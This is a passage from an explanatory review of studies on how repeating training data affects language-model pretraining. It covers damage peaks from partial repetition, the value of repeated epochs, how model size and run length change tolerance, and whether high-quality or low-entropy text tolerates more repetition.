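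Interleaving the two lowered the target-domain loss in all three domains tested. Without interleaving, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code to reach the same loss. The benefit largely disappeared when most of the target text was already spread through the first stage. Sedova and colleagues mixed their sources throughout training, so their runs probably had this benefit from the start.

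Kotha and Liang also further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens of Basque. Adding general text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. This comparison is less controlled because the added text also lengthened the training.

### Damage to general text

Four years earlier, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had studied how partial repetition affects a model's general ability, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). Such repetition happens by accident when filters miss duplicates in web corpora, and on purpose when developers repeat their better sources. The researchers trained every model on 100 billion tokens, typically with 90% unique text and 10% from a small repeated subset, and measured loss on held-out text from the main corpus. They kept the repeated share at 10% and varied the size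 of the subset, which could be 1% of the data seen ten times, for example, or 0.01% seen a thousand times.

The damage was greatest in the middle of this range. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its loss rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset fewer times, or a smaller subset many more times, did much less harm. The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so developers can monitor that loss as a warning sign.

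Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated tenth used up half of the model's capacity, the average training loss would be

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse on everything else. A large subset seen a few times is too big to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little capacity. Only a medium-sized subset can be memorised and also takes up a lot of capacity.

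Repetition harmed some abilities more than the rise in loss would suggest. When 3% of tokens were repeated at the most harmful frequency, general loss rose no more than it would have if the model had been 15% smaller. But on a copying test, in which the same paragraph appeared 11 times in a row, some models did as badly as ones a third of their size. Repetition also weakened induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation displaces general-purpose mechanisms, though they did not observe the displacement directly.

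These results are hard to apply to larger models because all of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that just two passes would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. With that much data, such a model would have had less than one training token per parameter, far fewer than developers use. The researchers noted that longer training would reduce the harm.

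Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* with token budgets that grew with model size, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They trained six models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. Again, 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents, which the models saw up to 20,000 times.

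Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of passes in this experiment, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a matching run without repeats. The peak came at about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens for the 34-million-parameter model and about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens for the 344-million-parameter model. Training length had little effect on where the peak occurred.

### What the 67% figure rests on

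Chudnovsky and colleagues converted these losses into compute. They fitted a curve to six runs without repetition, one for each model size, all at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

A repeat-free run would need less training compute (C, counted in arithmetic operations) to reach the same loss as the repeated run. For the 344-million-parameter model at its worst pass count, it would need 67% of the compute that the repeated run used. For the smallest model at its worst pass count, it would need 81%.

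The run was worth only 67% of its compute, which means that the repeated tenth left the model worse off than if that text had been left out. If the model had simply learned nothing from the repeated text, the run should have been worth about 90%.

The conversion makes a small difference in loss look large. On the fitted curve, the 344-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.93 without repeats, and a loss only 0.08 higher corresponds to a third less compute, so small errors in the curve matter. The curve has three constants fitted to only six points, each from a single run, and it misses some of them by up to 0.015. An error of that size in the repeated run's position could move the 67% to anywhere between about 62% and 72%. The first constant, 2.365, is the predicted loss with unlimited compute, well below any loss the researchers measured. They treat the percentages as point estimates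 and the peak as the robust finding. The rise of 1.0% to 4.2% does not depend on the curve, since it compares two measured losses.

### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads or training dynamics to complicate the explanation. The target depends on many features, but the learner can use only m of them, which stands in for a model's limited capacity. The training set holds n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each.

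To the learner, the influence of the hidden features looks like noise. Across different examples this noise varies and tends to average out. Copies of one example all carry the same noise, so it cannot. Repeating an example r times multiplies its weight in the fit by r, but multiplies the variance of its noise by r². As a share of the hidden features' variance, the error this adds on new data is

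tr[(C_u + r × C_d)⁻¹ × (C_u + r² × C_d) × (C_u + r × C_d)⁻¹]

C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Take 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and another 1,000 rows set aside for repeats. The formula gives approximately these values:

| How the 1,000 rows are filled | Added error |
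|---|---|
| 1,000 different examples, once each | 1% |
| 100 examples, 10 times each | 2% |
| 10 examples, 100 times each | 4% |
| 1 example, 1,000 times | 2% |

When each repeated example has only ten copies, none has enough weight to distort the fit much. A single example with a thousand copies dominates the fit wherever it applies, but it can distort only one of the 100 independent directions in which the learner's coefficients can vary. Ten examples with a hundred copies each still have enough weight to make the learner fit their noise, and they do so in ten directions.

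Giving the learner more features moves the peak to larger repeated sets, as in the language models. But Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the regression as an explanatory toy, and it does not estimate how many passes would harm a real model most.

### Costs at ordinary pass counts

Few developers would deliberately show a model anything 155 times. Chai and Xiong studied a more practical range, up to 32 passes. They trained models with 45 million parameters on web pages, code or books, and drew a fraction f of the tokens from a repeated subset of the same source. Every repeated mixture had a higher loss than fresh text of the same kind, and the excess loss, ΔL, followed

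ΔL ∝ f^1.63 × z_sub^0.53, where z_sub = (r − 1) × N / (f × D/r)

The quantity z_sub is the number of extra passes divided by the subset's unique tokens per parameter. At a given z_sub, doubling the repeated fraction f roughly triples the penalty from repetition, while doubling z_sub at a given f raises it by only 44%. Because z_sub also depends on f, the two effects partly offset each other. For a given model and token budget, the penalty grows almost in proportion to f × r, where r is the number of passes.

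These increases in loss were about a quarter of what Chai and Xiong's whole-corpus formula implies, even after scaling the formula's estimate down by the repeated fraction. In a related experiment at 20 tokens per parameter, drawing half of the budget from a subset seen eight times raised a 45-million-parameter model's loss on web text by 0.032 bits per byte. With two passes, the increase was 0.004.

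How the repeats are distributed also matters. Drawing half of the tokens from a subset seen twice leaves the same number of unique tokens as drawing a third from a subset seen four times. The second arrangement was worse in all 18 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.004 bits per byte. This agrees with the rising side of the peak that Chudnovsky and colleagues found. The fit has no peak, so it must fail somewhere beyond the 32 passes it covers.

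### Reconciling the results

| Study | Repeated share | Passes | Loss measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 1.9% to 9.5% | about 20 | the scarce domain | lowest loss |
| Chai and Xiong | up to 100% | 2 to 32 | the same source as the fresh text | cost grows with share × passes |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 10% | about 100 | general text | like a model less than half the size |
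| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 10% | 155 to 1,400 | general text | up to 4.2% higher |

In the experiments where repetition did harm, the repeated documents came from the same corpus as the rest of the training data. Each repeat replaced a new document that was just as useful, so repetition could hardly have helped. In the German experiments, each repeat replaced English text, from which a model learns much less about German. A developer who has run out of new German text also has to choose between repeating German and adding English.

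The amounts of text also differ greatly. In its worst case, the 34-million-parameter model saw about as many words as a short novel 1,400 times. The smallest German set was a thousand times larger, and the models saw it about 20 times. Chai and Xiong's broader experiments on web text suggest that general loss can stay almost unchanged with that much repetition. The largest number of passes that raised loss by no more than 0.01 bits per byte was about 2.7 × f^(−0.87), where f is the fraction of tokens that are repeated. This comes to five passes when half of the tokens are repeated and 20 when a tenth are.

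Sedova and colleagues' benchmark results support the same conclusion. They tested each model in English at the point where its German loss was lowest. The 101-million-parameter model averaged 43.7% on English tasks when trained with the 50-million-token German set and 39.7% with the billion-token set. The run with the smaller set made at least roughly twice as many passes over its German data but spent far less of its training budget on German. English ability therefore seems to have suffered more from the loss of English training text than from repetition. Ruling out a smaller effect of repetition would require a comparison with an English-only run.

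The main doubt concerns large models, because the most damaging number of passes falls as models grow. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a trend that predicts this number to be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, well within the range that developers use. But that model is twenty times the size of their largest, and at 70 billion parameters the same formula gives less than one pass, which is impossible. They advise against using it for exact predictions. The nearest measurement at that scale is more reassuring, because Muennighoff and colleagues found the 0.5% gap at 8.7 billion parameters after repeating all of the text four times, not just a tenth of it.

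## Do larger models and longer runs tolerate more epochs or fewer?

Studies seem to contradict one another on both model size and run length. In the 2023 experiments with T5, larger models overfitted more on repeated text, and Sedova and colleagues found that larger models did best with fewer passes over a scarce source. But Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes rises slightly as models grow. On run length, Chai and Xiong report that repeated tokens keep more of their value when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, whereas Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, concluded that they keep less.

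Results on model size conflict mostly because the experiments held different things fixed. Researchers can train a larger model on the same text as a smaller one, or give it more text in proportion to its size. Chai and Xiong did both, and one quantity explains the direction of their results.

### Value and cost

Chai and Xiong express the worth of repeats in fresh tokens. If U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss in a single pass, then

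value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

A value of 1 means repeats were as good as new text, 0 means they added nothing, and a negative value means the model would have done better to stop after one pass. The value is an average over all the repeats, so the last pass is worth less than this average.

The main experiment trained each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on Common Crawl web text, with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. Going from two epochs to eight lowered the value from about 0.9 to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 at 300. Model size made little difference at a given number of tokens per parameter, with the five sizes within 0.10 of each other at eight or more epochs.

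Chai and Xiong summarise this with the number of epochs at which a repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

half-value epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300.

The cost of repetition, measured as excess loss, depends on

z = (R − 1) × N/U

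which is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues use the same ratio in the simplest version of their penalty law. Across the runs whose excess loss stood out from noise (113 of 140), Chai and Xiong found

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the number of extra epochs or parameters roughly doubles the penalty from repetition, and doubling the unique text roughly halves it.

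For a model with 1 billion parameters that makes four passes over 5 billion unique tokens, z is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. Losses in these experiments are around 1 bit per byte, so the excess is roughly 1%. The table shows the effect of changing the run.

| Run | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | z | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 billion | 5 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
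| Larger model, same text | 2 billion | 5 billion | 4 | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| Larger model, more text | 2 billion | 10 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| More epochs | 1 billion | 5 billion | 8 | 1.4 | 0.029 |

The original run has 20 training tokens per parameter, so its four epochs are below the half-value count of 5.5. Adding epochs increases D, which also raises the half-value count. For this corpus and model, solving R = 2.7 × (R × U/N)^0.24 shows that the two counts are equal at about six epochs.

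Longer runs tolerate more repetition when the extra length comes from more unique text, because the excess loss from repeating shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text. With ten times as much unique text and the same model and epoch count, the excess loss falls about twelvefold. The improvement from replacing the repeats with fresh text also shrinks, because the loss curve is flatter at this larger scale, but only by about a third. Repeats therefore provide a larger share of the improvement that fresh text would have given. This doesn't apply to extending a run on the same corpus, which only adds epochs.

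### Three ways to enlarge a model

Chai and Xiong trained eight models, with 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The table shows the five largest. The best epoch counts come from a curve through the measured losses, which are in bits per byte.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Loss, 1 epoch | Loss, 4 epochs | Loss, 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.106 | 1.032 | 1.019 |
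| 252 million | 7.9 | 1.084 | 1.007 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 1.095 | 0.994 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.550 |

The best number of epochs was roughly 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, so a model four times as large should train for about half as many epochs on the same text. The three smallest models showed no clear rise in loss even at 64 epochs. The 2-billion-parameter model still had a lower loss after four epochs than the 127-million-parameter model reached at any point. With two epochs, a repeated token was worth 0.93 to 1.01 fresh tokens for models from 59 million to 1 billion parameters. With four epochs, a repeated token was worth an average of 0.81 fresh tokens for the smallest of these models and 0.59 for the largest.

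Chai and Xiong next trained seven models, with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. On web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 and did not fall as the models grew. On code, it drifted down from 3.1 to 2.5.

Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset that it saw eight times. As model size increased from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the excess loss fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte on web text and from 0.034 to 0.027 on code.

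The way parameters are counted explains this last improvement. The N in z includes all parameters, even those in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Chai and Xiong set their token budgets by the non-embedding parameters alone. The total was 1.71 times the non-embedding count in the experiment's smallest model and 1.08 times in its largest. For the same budget, z therefore fell as the models grew, by enough to predict a 22% to 39% reduction in the penalty from repetition. The measured reductions were 33% and 21%. A ratio of 1.08 cannot fall much further, so this effect should nearly vanish in larger models.

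The directions of these trends are more reliable than the epoch counts. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the formula from the first experiment gives about seven epochs, but the second experiment, also on web text, found about four. The two experiments used different model designs, batch sizes and learning rates. In addition, z does not always capture the whole effect of model size. In further runs on a mixed corpus, the excess loss still grew with model size at a fixed token budget, but more slowly than z implies.

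### The mild rise in mixtures

Li and colleagues saw both trends in their experiments. As the models grew, the best number of passes over a specialised source fell towards one when every model trained on the same number of tokens, but rose when the number of tokens per parameter was held constant at a ratio above 100.

The estimated best number of passes for each source is the lowest point of a quadratic curve fitted to the loss at one to seven passes. This estimate rose slightly with model size, with a correlation of 0.40. For mathematics, it stayed at about five or six passes across the model sizes.

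In this design, the source's unique tokens grow in proportion to the model, as in Chai and Xiong's second experiment. Chai and Xiong's results on web text are similar, as their best epoch count also rose slightly, from 3.7 at 23 million parameters to 4.2 at 1.2 billion. The studies differ on code, where the best count rose slightly in one and fell slightly in the other. Li and colleagues mixed their code with web text, whereas Chai and Xiong repeated a code-only corpus.

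Li and colleagues explain the two trends with a simplified linear model. The frequencies of "knowledge units" in the data follow a power law, and a model of size N can represent the N most frequent units. Repeated training steps bring the model closer to the correct answer for each unit but also make it fit the noise in the examples. If the data stay the same, a larger model adds rarer units for which it has few examples, so beyond a certain size, the harm from fitting noise outweighs the gains after fewer steps. If the dataset size D grows with the model, the best number of steps grows as a power of D. The theory supports only the direction of these trends, because it counts training steps that each use the entire dataset, while a real epoch contains many smaller updates.

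One of their results does not follow from z. When they varied the amount of unique text fourfold, the best number of passes hardly changed (the correlation between the two was 0.018). In Chai and Xiong's whole-corpus experiments, a fourfold increase would roughly double the best number of passes. The mixture may explain the difference, because repeating a set four times as large also displaces four times as much web text.

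### Do repeats lose value in longer runs?

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, for up to 64 epochs. They kept the 2023 effective-data formula but let R*, its limit on what repeats can add, vary with scale:

R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

The natural logarithm of K is 10.93. With a constant R*, the error on runs left out of the fit was about 40% higher, so some dependence on scale seems real. The formula gives these approximate values:

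| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Most that repeats can add, in fresh passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 20 | 19 |
| 600 million | 20 | 4.0 |
| 600 million | 160 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 80 | 0.8 |

Both larger models and more text per parameter seem to make repetition less useful. Multiplying out the formula shows that these are nearly the same effect, because the powers of N almost cancel and leave R* proportional to U^(−0.42) × N^0.01. For a fixed corpus, the limit barely depends on model size, and it falls as the corpus grows. The exponents have wide confidence intervals, so the cancellation may be partly accidental. The formula also does not reproduce the main result of the fixed-corpus experiment, in which large models overfitted sooner. Like the 2023 formula, it cannot describe a loss that rises with repetition.

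Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend with tokens per parameter. The two papers define this ratio differently, but that does not explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens and Chai and Xiong count all training tokens, so at a given number of epochs one ratio is a fixed multiple of the other.

The estimated value of repeated tokens depends on the method of inference. Chai and Xiong infer it from the measured losses of single-pass runs. Qin and colleagues fit a scaling law to their runs and use it to calculate how much fresh data would produce each observed loss. Late in training, the loss curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large number of tokens. In an example from Chai and Xiong, a 59-million-parameter model reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte after two passes over 25 billion tokens, compared with 1.0296 after 50 billion fresh tokens.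 They calculate a value of 0.85 for each repeated token, but a change of 0.002 in the loss could move that value to anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

The law that Qin and colleagues fitted is typically off by about 4% of the loss for single-pass runs, much more than the 0.5% by which four epochs raised the loss in the largest comparison of 2023. The fit is also sensitive to outliers. Dropping the 15 worst-fitting runs out of 356 raised the exponent on data from 0.30 to 0.44, which changes how many tokens a given drop in loss represents. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any misfit in the single-pass law ends up in their estimates of value.

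When Chai and Xiong used a fitted law to infer the value of repeats in their own runs, that value no longer rose with tokens per parameter and showed no consistent trend. The method can therefore hide a trend, but this doesn't prove that the decline found by Qin and colleagues is an artefact. The training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and used values as high as 1.6 in heavily repeated runs, while Chai and Xiong used none. Strong weight decay reduces overfitting, and overfitting made repeats worthless in Chai and Xiong's shortest runs. Repeats could therefore gain value with run length under one recipe and lose it under the other. Reading the value of repeats from measured single-pass curves, with tuned weight decay, would settle whether the decline is real.

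Until then, Qin and colleagues' advice on epochs calls for caution. They recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or longer runs. This advice extrapolates the disputed trend to five times the size of their largest model.

### Spending more compute on a fixed corpus

A developer who has no more text can still use more compute by enlarging the model or adding epochs. If compute and the amount of unique text, U, are fixed, doubling the model's size halves the number of epochs.

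Muennighoff and colleagues recommended raising both parameters and epochs as compute grows on a fixed dataset, with epochs rising slightly faster. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 arithmetic operations. The standard Chinchilla split for that compute is a model of about 8.7 billion parameters trained for seven epochs. Their own scaling law gave 27% fewer parameters, or about 6.3 billion, trained for about ten epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

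Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and, past a certain amount of compute, fewer epochs. They trained the model that each of three laws predicted to be best for the same text and compute. Each cell below gives parameters, epochs and perplexity (lower is better).

| Unique tokens | Compute | Chinchilla law | 2023 effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
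| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The run chosen using the penalty law performed best each time, and it also had the best average on 19 benchmark tasks. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the result worse under the other two laws, because the runs chosen using them overfitted.

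Refitting the base law reverses the 2023 advice, but the 6.3-billion-parameter model still outperformed the 8.7-billion-parameter model in the actual runs. If loss has a single minimum across model sizes at equal compute, an even larger model would have done worse than both. This is only one pair of runs, though they were far larger than any of the tests in the table.

The amount of text per parameter probably explains much of the difference. The 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table trained on 0.7 tokens per parameter, repeats included, while the models in the 2023 test trained on about 20 and 38. At 0.7 tokens per parameter, the penalty for repetition is a large part of the loss, and its exact shape determines the best split between model size and epochs. In Lovelace and colleagues' most flexible law, the penalty rises more steeply with extra epochs than with model size, so doubling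 the model and cutting eight epochs to four lowers the penalty by 39%. If the penalty were proportional to z, the same change would lower it by 14%.

Chai and Xiong make a third recommendation, which is to increase model size and epochs together up to a limit. They combined their excess-loss formula with a Chinchilla fit to find the lowest predicted loss at each amount of compute. The best runs had 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, slightly below the 25 that the same fit recommends for fresh text. To keep this ratio nearly constant, a run with four times as much compute should use a model about twice as large and train it for about twice as many epochs.

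With 500 million unique tokens, predicted loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion, it stopped improving at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Both epoch counts are close to the half-value count. Up to these points, the exact split between parameters and epochs hardly matters. A developer who ignored the harm from repetition would choose a model up to a fifth smaller and lose at most 0.002 bits per byte.

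These figures come from a fitted surface. In the fixed-corpus experiment, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.70 instead of about 0.5, which is closer to Lovelace and colleagues' advice. The surface also excludes runs with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, but Lovelace and colleagues' results show that loss can keep falling in that range. With 500 million unique tokens, the 2.2-billion-parameter model used about eight times the compute at Chai and Xiong's limit and still improved on a smaller model.

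That improvement also has a limit. For the same 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, the penalty law gave an optimum of 5 billion parameters and two epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 17.73 that the 2.2-billion-parameter model reached with less compute. With ten times the weight decay, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs reached 16.63. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* likewise reports that loss keeps falling with model size when weight decay is about 30 times the usual value. The limit therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the corpus.

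### The largest scale tested

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the largest models in these experiments, with 8.7 billion parameters, and their longest runs used 900 billion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues tested their recommendations on models with up to 5 billion parameters, but fitted their penalty to runs on repeated data with models of at most 500 million. Chai and Xiong went up to 2 billion parameters, and Qin and colleagues to 600 million.

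The 2023 test of how to split compute used about a hundredth as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3*. Current models also train on more tokens per parameter than these experiments covered. The 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* trained on about 850 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a half-value count of about 14 epochs at that ratio, but their measurements stop at 300.

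## Does high-quality text tolerate more repetition than ordinary text?

Developers usually repeat the text they consider best, but the most direct comparison of web pages ranked by a quality filter did not find that higher-ranked pages tolerate more repetition. Tolerance does vary by subject, and seems to be highest for mathematics. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether predictable text, such as code, is safer or riskier to repeat.

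### Three meanings of quality

In work on web data, quality usually means a classifier's score. Developers train a small program to recognise documents that resemble chosen good examples, then keep the highest-scoring pages. DCLM-baseline, a widely used web dataset, consists of the top 10% of documents from a larger dataset, RefinedWeb. Other researchers call a dataset better if models trained on it get higher benchmark scores for the same number of tokens. Studies of repetition also rank sources by prediction loss, where the "easiest" text is the text a trained model predicts with the smallest errors.

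These measures can disagree. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compared several ways of ranking datasets by quality. In a controlled series, gains increased in order of data quality, but this pattern did not appear when a classifier's score set the ranking. Low loss is even further from the everyday meaning of quality. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained the same model on ten corpora. Its loss fell to 0.26 per token on census records in a fixed template and only to 4.91 on Korean web pages, though few people would consider census records the better training text.

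### Filtered web text

The idea that quality protects against overfitting goes back at least to *Galactica* (2022). Its developers suspected that either the curation of the corpus or the nature of scientific text had kept their models from overfitting for four epochs, but they did not test either explanation.

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* tested whether high-quality text tolerates more repetition, using Wikipedia as the high-quality source. One T5 model trained on 134 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on 134 million tokens of C4, each for 256 epochs. After further training on a reading-comprehension task, the Wikipedia model answered 79.4% of questions exactly right and the C4 model 79.9%. Models pretrained on 34 billion tokens of either source scored 82.4%. Wikipedia therefore tolerated repetition no better than C4, at least at 256 epochs, which is far more than normal practice.

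Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline more realistically in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They gave models with 1 billion parameters about as many unique tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, then trained them for more and more epochs. Heavy repetition raised perplexity on held-out C4 text by a similar amount for all three datasets. Diminishing returns were harder to measure on a set of 22 benchmark tasks, but the better datasets did not seem to tolerate more repetition there either.

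DCLM-baseline can still be the best of the three datasets to repeat, because its performance starts at a higher level. With stronger weight decay, ten epochs of it gave better benchmark results than one epoch of RefinedWeb. But a higher starting level does not mean that performance declines more slowly with repetition, so a high classifier score alone does not justify more epochs.

Fang and colleagues tested every model on C4, so they could have missed overfitting that shows only on text like a model's own training data. The three datasets they compared all consist of filtered web pages, and they caution that code and mathematics may behave differently.

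In a further test, they removed near-duplicates from DCLM-baseline. Between one epoch and ten, the average benchmark score fell from 55.0 to 49.0 with the original dataset and from 53.3 to 49.5 with the deduplicated one. The original was better at one epoch but lost more by ten. The test is weak evidence of a difference, however, because both versions lost 5.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

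### What developers report

By contrast, the Chinese AI company MiniMax found in *MiniMax-01* (2025) that low-quality text did substantially worse after more than two epochs, while high-quality text remained useful for up to four. The company used an earlier language model to score documents, mainly for depth of knowledge and practical helpfulness. It then trained small models on 40 billion tokens, half from ordinary web pages and half from the text being tested. To make these runs comparable with the full run, it removed duplicates and reduced the text until each small run repeated it as often as the full run would.

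That procedure is sound, but MiniMax published no scores for the comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. MiniMax also judged the models by multiple-choice benchmarks. Poor text may contain less of what those benchmarks test, in which case extra passes would stop helping sooner even if the model overfitted both kinds of text equally. MiniMax's low-quality text may also have been worse than anything in C4, which is a cleaned dataset.

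Other developers' statements are often cited as evidence that high-quality text tolerates more repetition, but they don't show this. *Loop the Loopies!* uses four epochs because, in earlier work, repeating good text had been more effective than one pass over a larger, weaker corpus. That could be true even if both kinds of text lost value at the same rate when repeated. *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) recommends six epochs for high-quality web pages and eight for mathematics, but its tests varied the number of epochs only for text already classed as high-quality.

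The highest repetition counts come from *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), which mixed 0.8 billion unique tokens of mathematics with web pages. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 to 175 passes over the mathematics, and the peak came later when more training text separated the passes. The study calls the mathematics high-quality and the web pages low-quality, but it repeated and tested only the mathematics, so it cannot separate the effect of quality from that of subject matter. Changing the spacing also changed the share of mathematics in the mixture, which itself affects accuracy.

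### Differences between subject areas

Li and colleagues compared four domains in two experiments. In the main one, each extra pass over a domain's text replaced fresh web text. In the second, they kept each domain's share of the training run fixed, so repeated text replaced new text from the same domain.

| Domain | Passes with the lowest loss | When repeats replace new text from the domain |
|---|---|---|
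| Mathematics | 5 to 6 | loss rises only slightly up to four passes |
| Code | 4 to 5 | loss rises more noticeably |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 | loss rises sharply beyond two passes |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 | loss rises more noticeably |

Across all runs of the main experiment, the best number of passes correlated at −0.944 with the lowest loss reached. Li and colleagues conclude that domains with lower loss can generally benefit from more repetition and suggest using a domain's loss to choose which pass counts to test.

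The correlation is less informative than it looks. Its data points cover several model sizes and amounts of text but only four domains, so it depends largely on how loss and the best number of passes happen to vary across those four. Another result in the same paper also counts against loss as the cause. Training on more unique mathematics lowered the loss but hardly changed the best number of passes. If a lower loss made repetition safer, that number should have risen.

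### Unlearned knowledge and fitted noise

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with their linear model of knowledge units. Suppose that one unit has a true value θ and appears in m of the D training examples, each time with random noise of variance σ². Every training step moves the learner's estimate part of the way towards the average of those m examples. After r steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is

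x = (1 − ηm/D)^r

where η is the step size. The expected squared error on this unit is then

x² × θ² + (1 − x)² × σ²/m

The first term, unlearned knowledge, shrinks with every step, while the second, fitted noise, grows. The full model adds up these errors over all units, weighting each unit by how often it occurs.

For a single unit, the error is lowest when x = (σ²/m) / (θ² + σ²/m). The table shows what this implies if θ² is 1 and each step halves the remaining gap.

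| Noise (σ²/m) | Best number of steps | Lowest error | Later rise if training never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Li and colleagues prove that in the full model, more noise never increases the best number of steps. When the noise is very small, the best number grows with the logarithm of 1/σ², so each tenfold reduction in noise adds about the same number of steps.

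Noise also raises the lowest error, so the theory connects a high loss with few useful passes. But a source can also have a high loss because the model still has a lot to learn from it. In the formula, this corresponds to a larger θ², which makes more steps worthwhile. Medical text and Wikipedia are full of rare facts, so their higher loss could come from either cause. Li and colleagues did not measure noise separately, so the theory is a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

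### The opposite result for code

Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens of each and up to 16 epochs. They described each source by its unigram entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the fraction of the source's tokens that are token t. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up much of the text. GitHub code had the lowest entropy of the seven sources.

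Loss on every source fell for the first four or eight epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Sources with higher entropy tended to show a smaller rise (a correlation of −0.89 across the seven sources), and a measure based on file compression ranked the sources in the same order. Chai and Xiong conclude that lower-entropy text tolerates less repetition.

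The contrast was similar in the experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. Every model trained on web pages was still better after 12 epochs than after one, whereas the models trained on code were worse by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

High-quality and ordinary text tolerate early repetition about equally well. For web pages, scientific papers, books, code and Wikipedia alike, a second epoch on 1 billion unique tokens gave 98% to 101% of the improvement that another 1 billion fresh tokens would have given.

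### Can both results be right?

The studies partly measure different things. Li and colleagues looked for the number of passes with the lowest loss and tested no more than seven, so they could not have seen a steep rise at 16. Chai and Xiong's seven-source experiment goes from four passes to eight, a gap too wide to distinguish an optimum of 3 to 4 passes from one of 4 to 5.

A disagreement remains, however, because code also reached its lowest loss earlier than web pages did in the experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The regression model also cannot produce a late optimum followed by a steep rise for predictable text. In the table above, the source with the least noise has both the latest optimum and the smallest rise.

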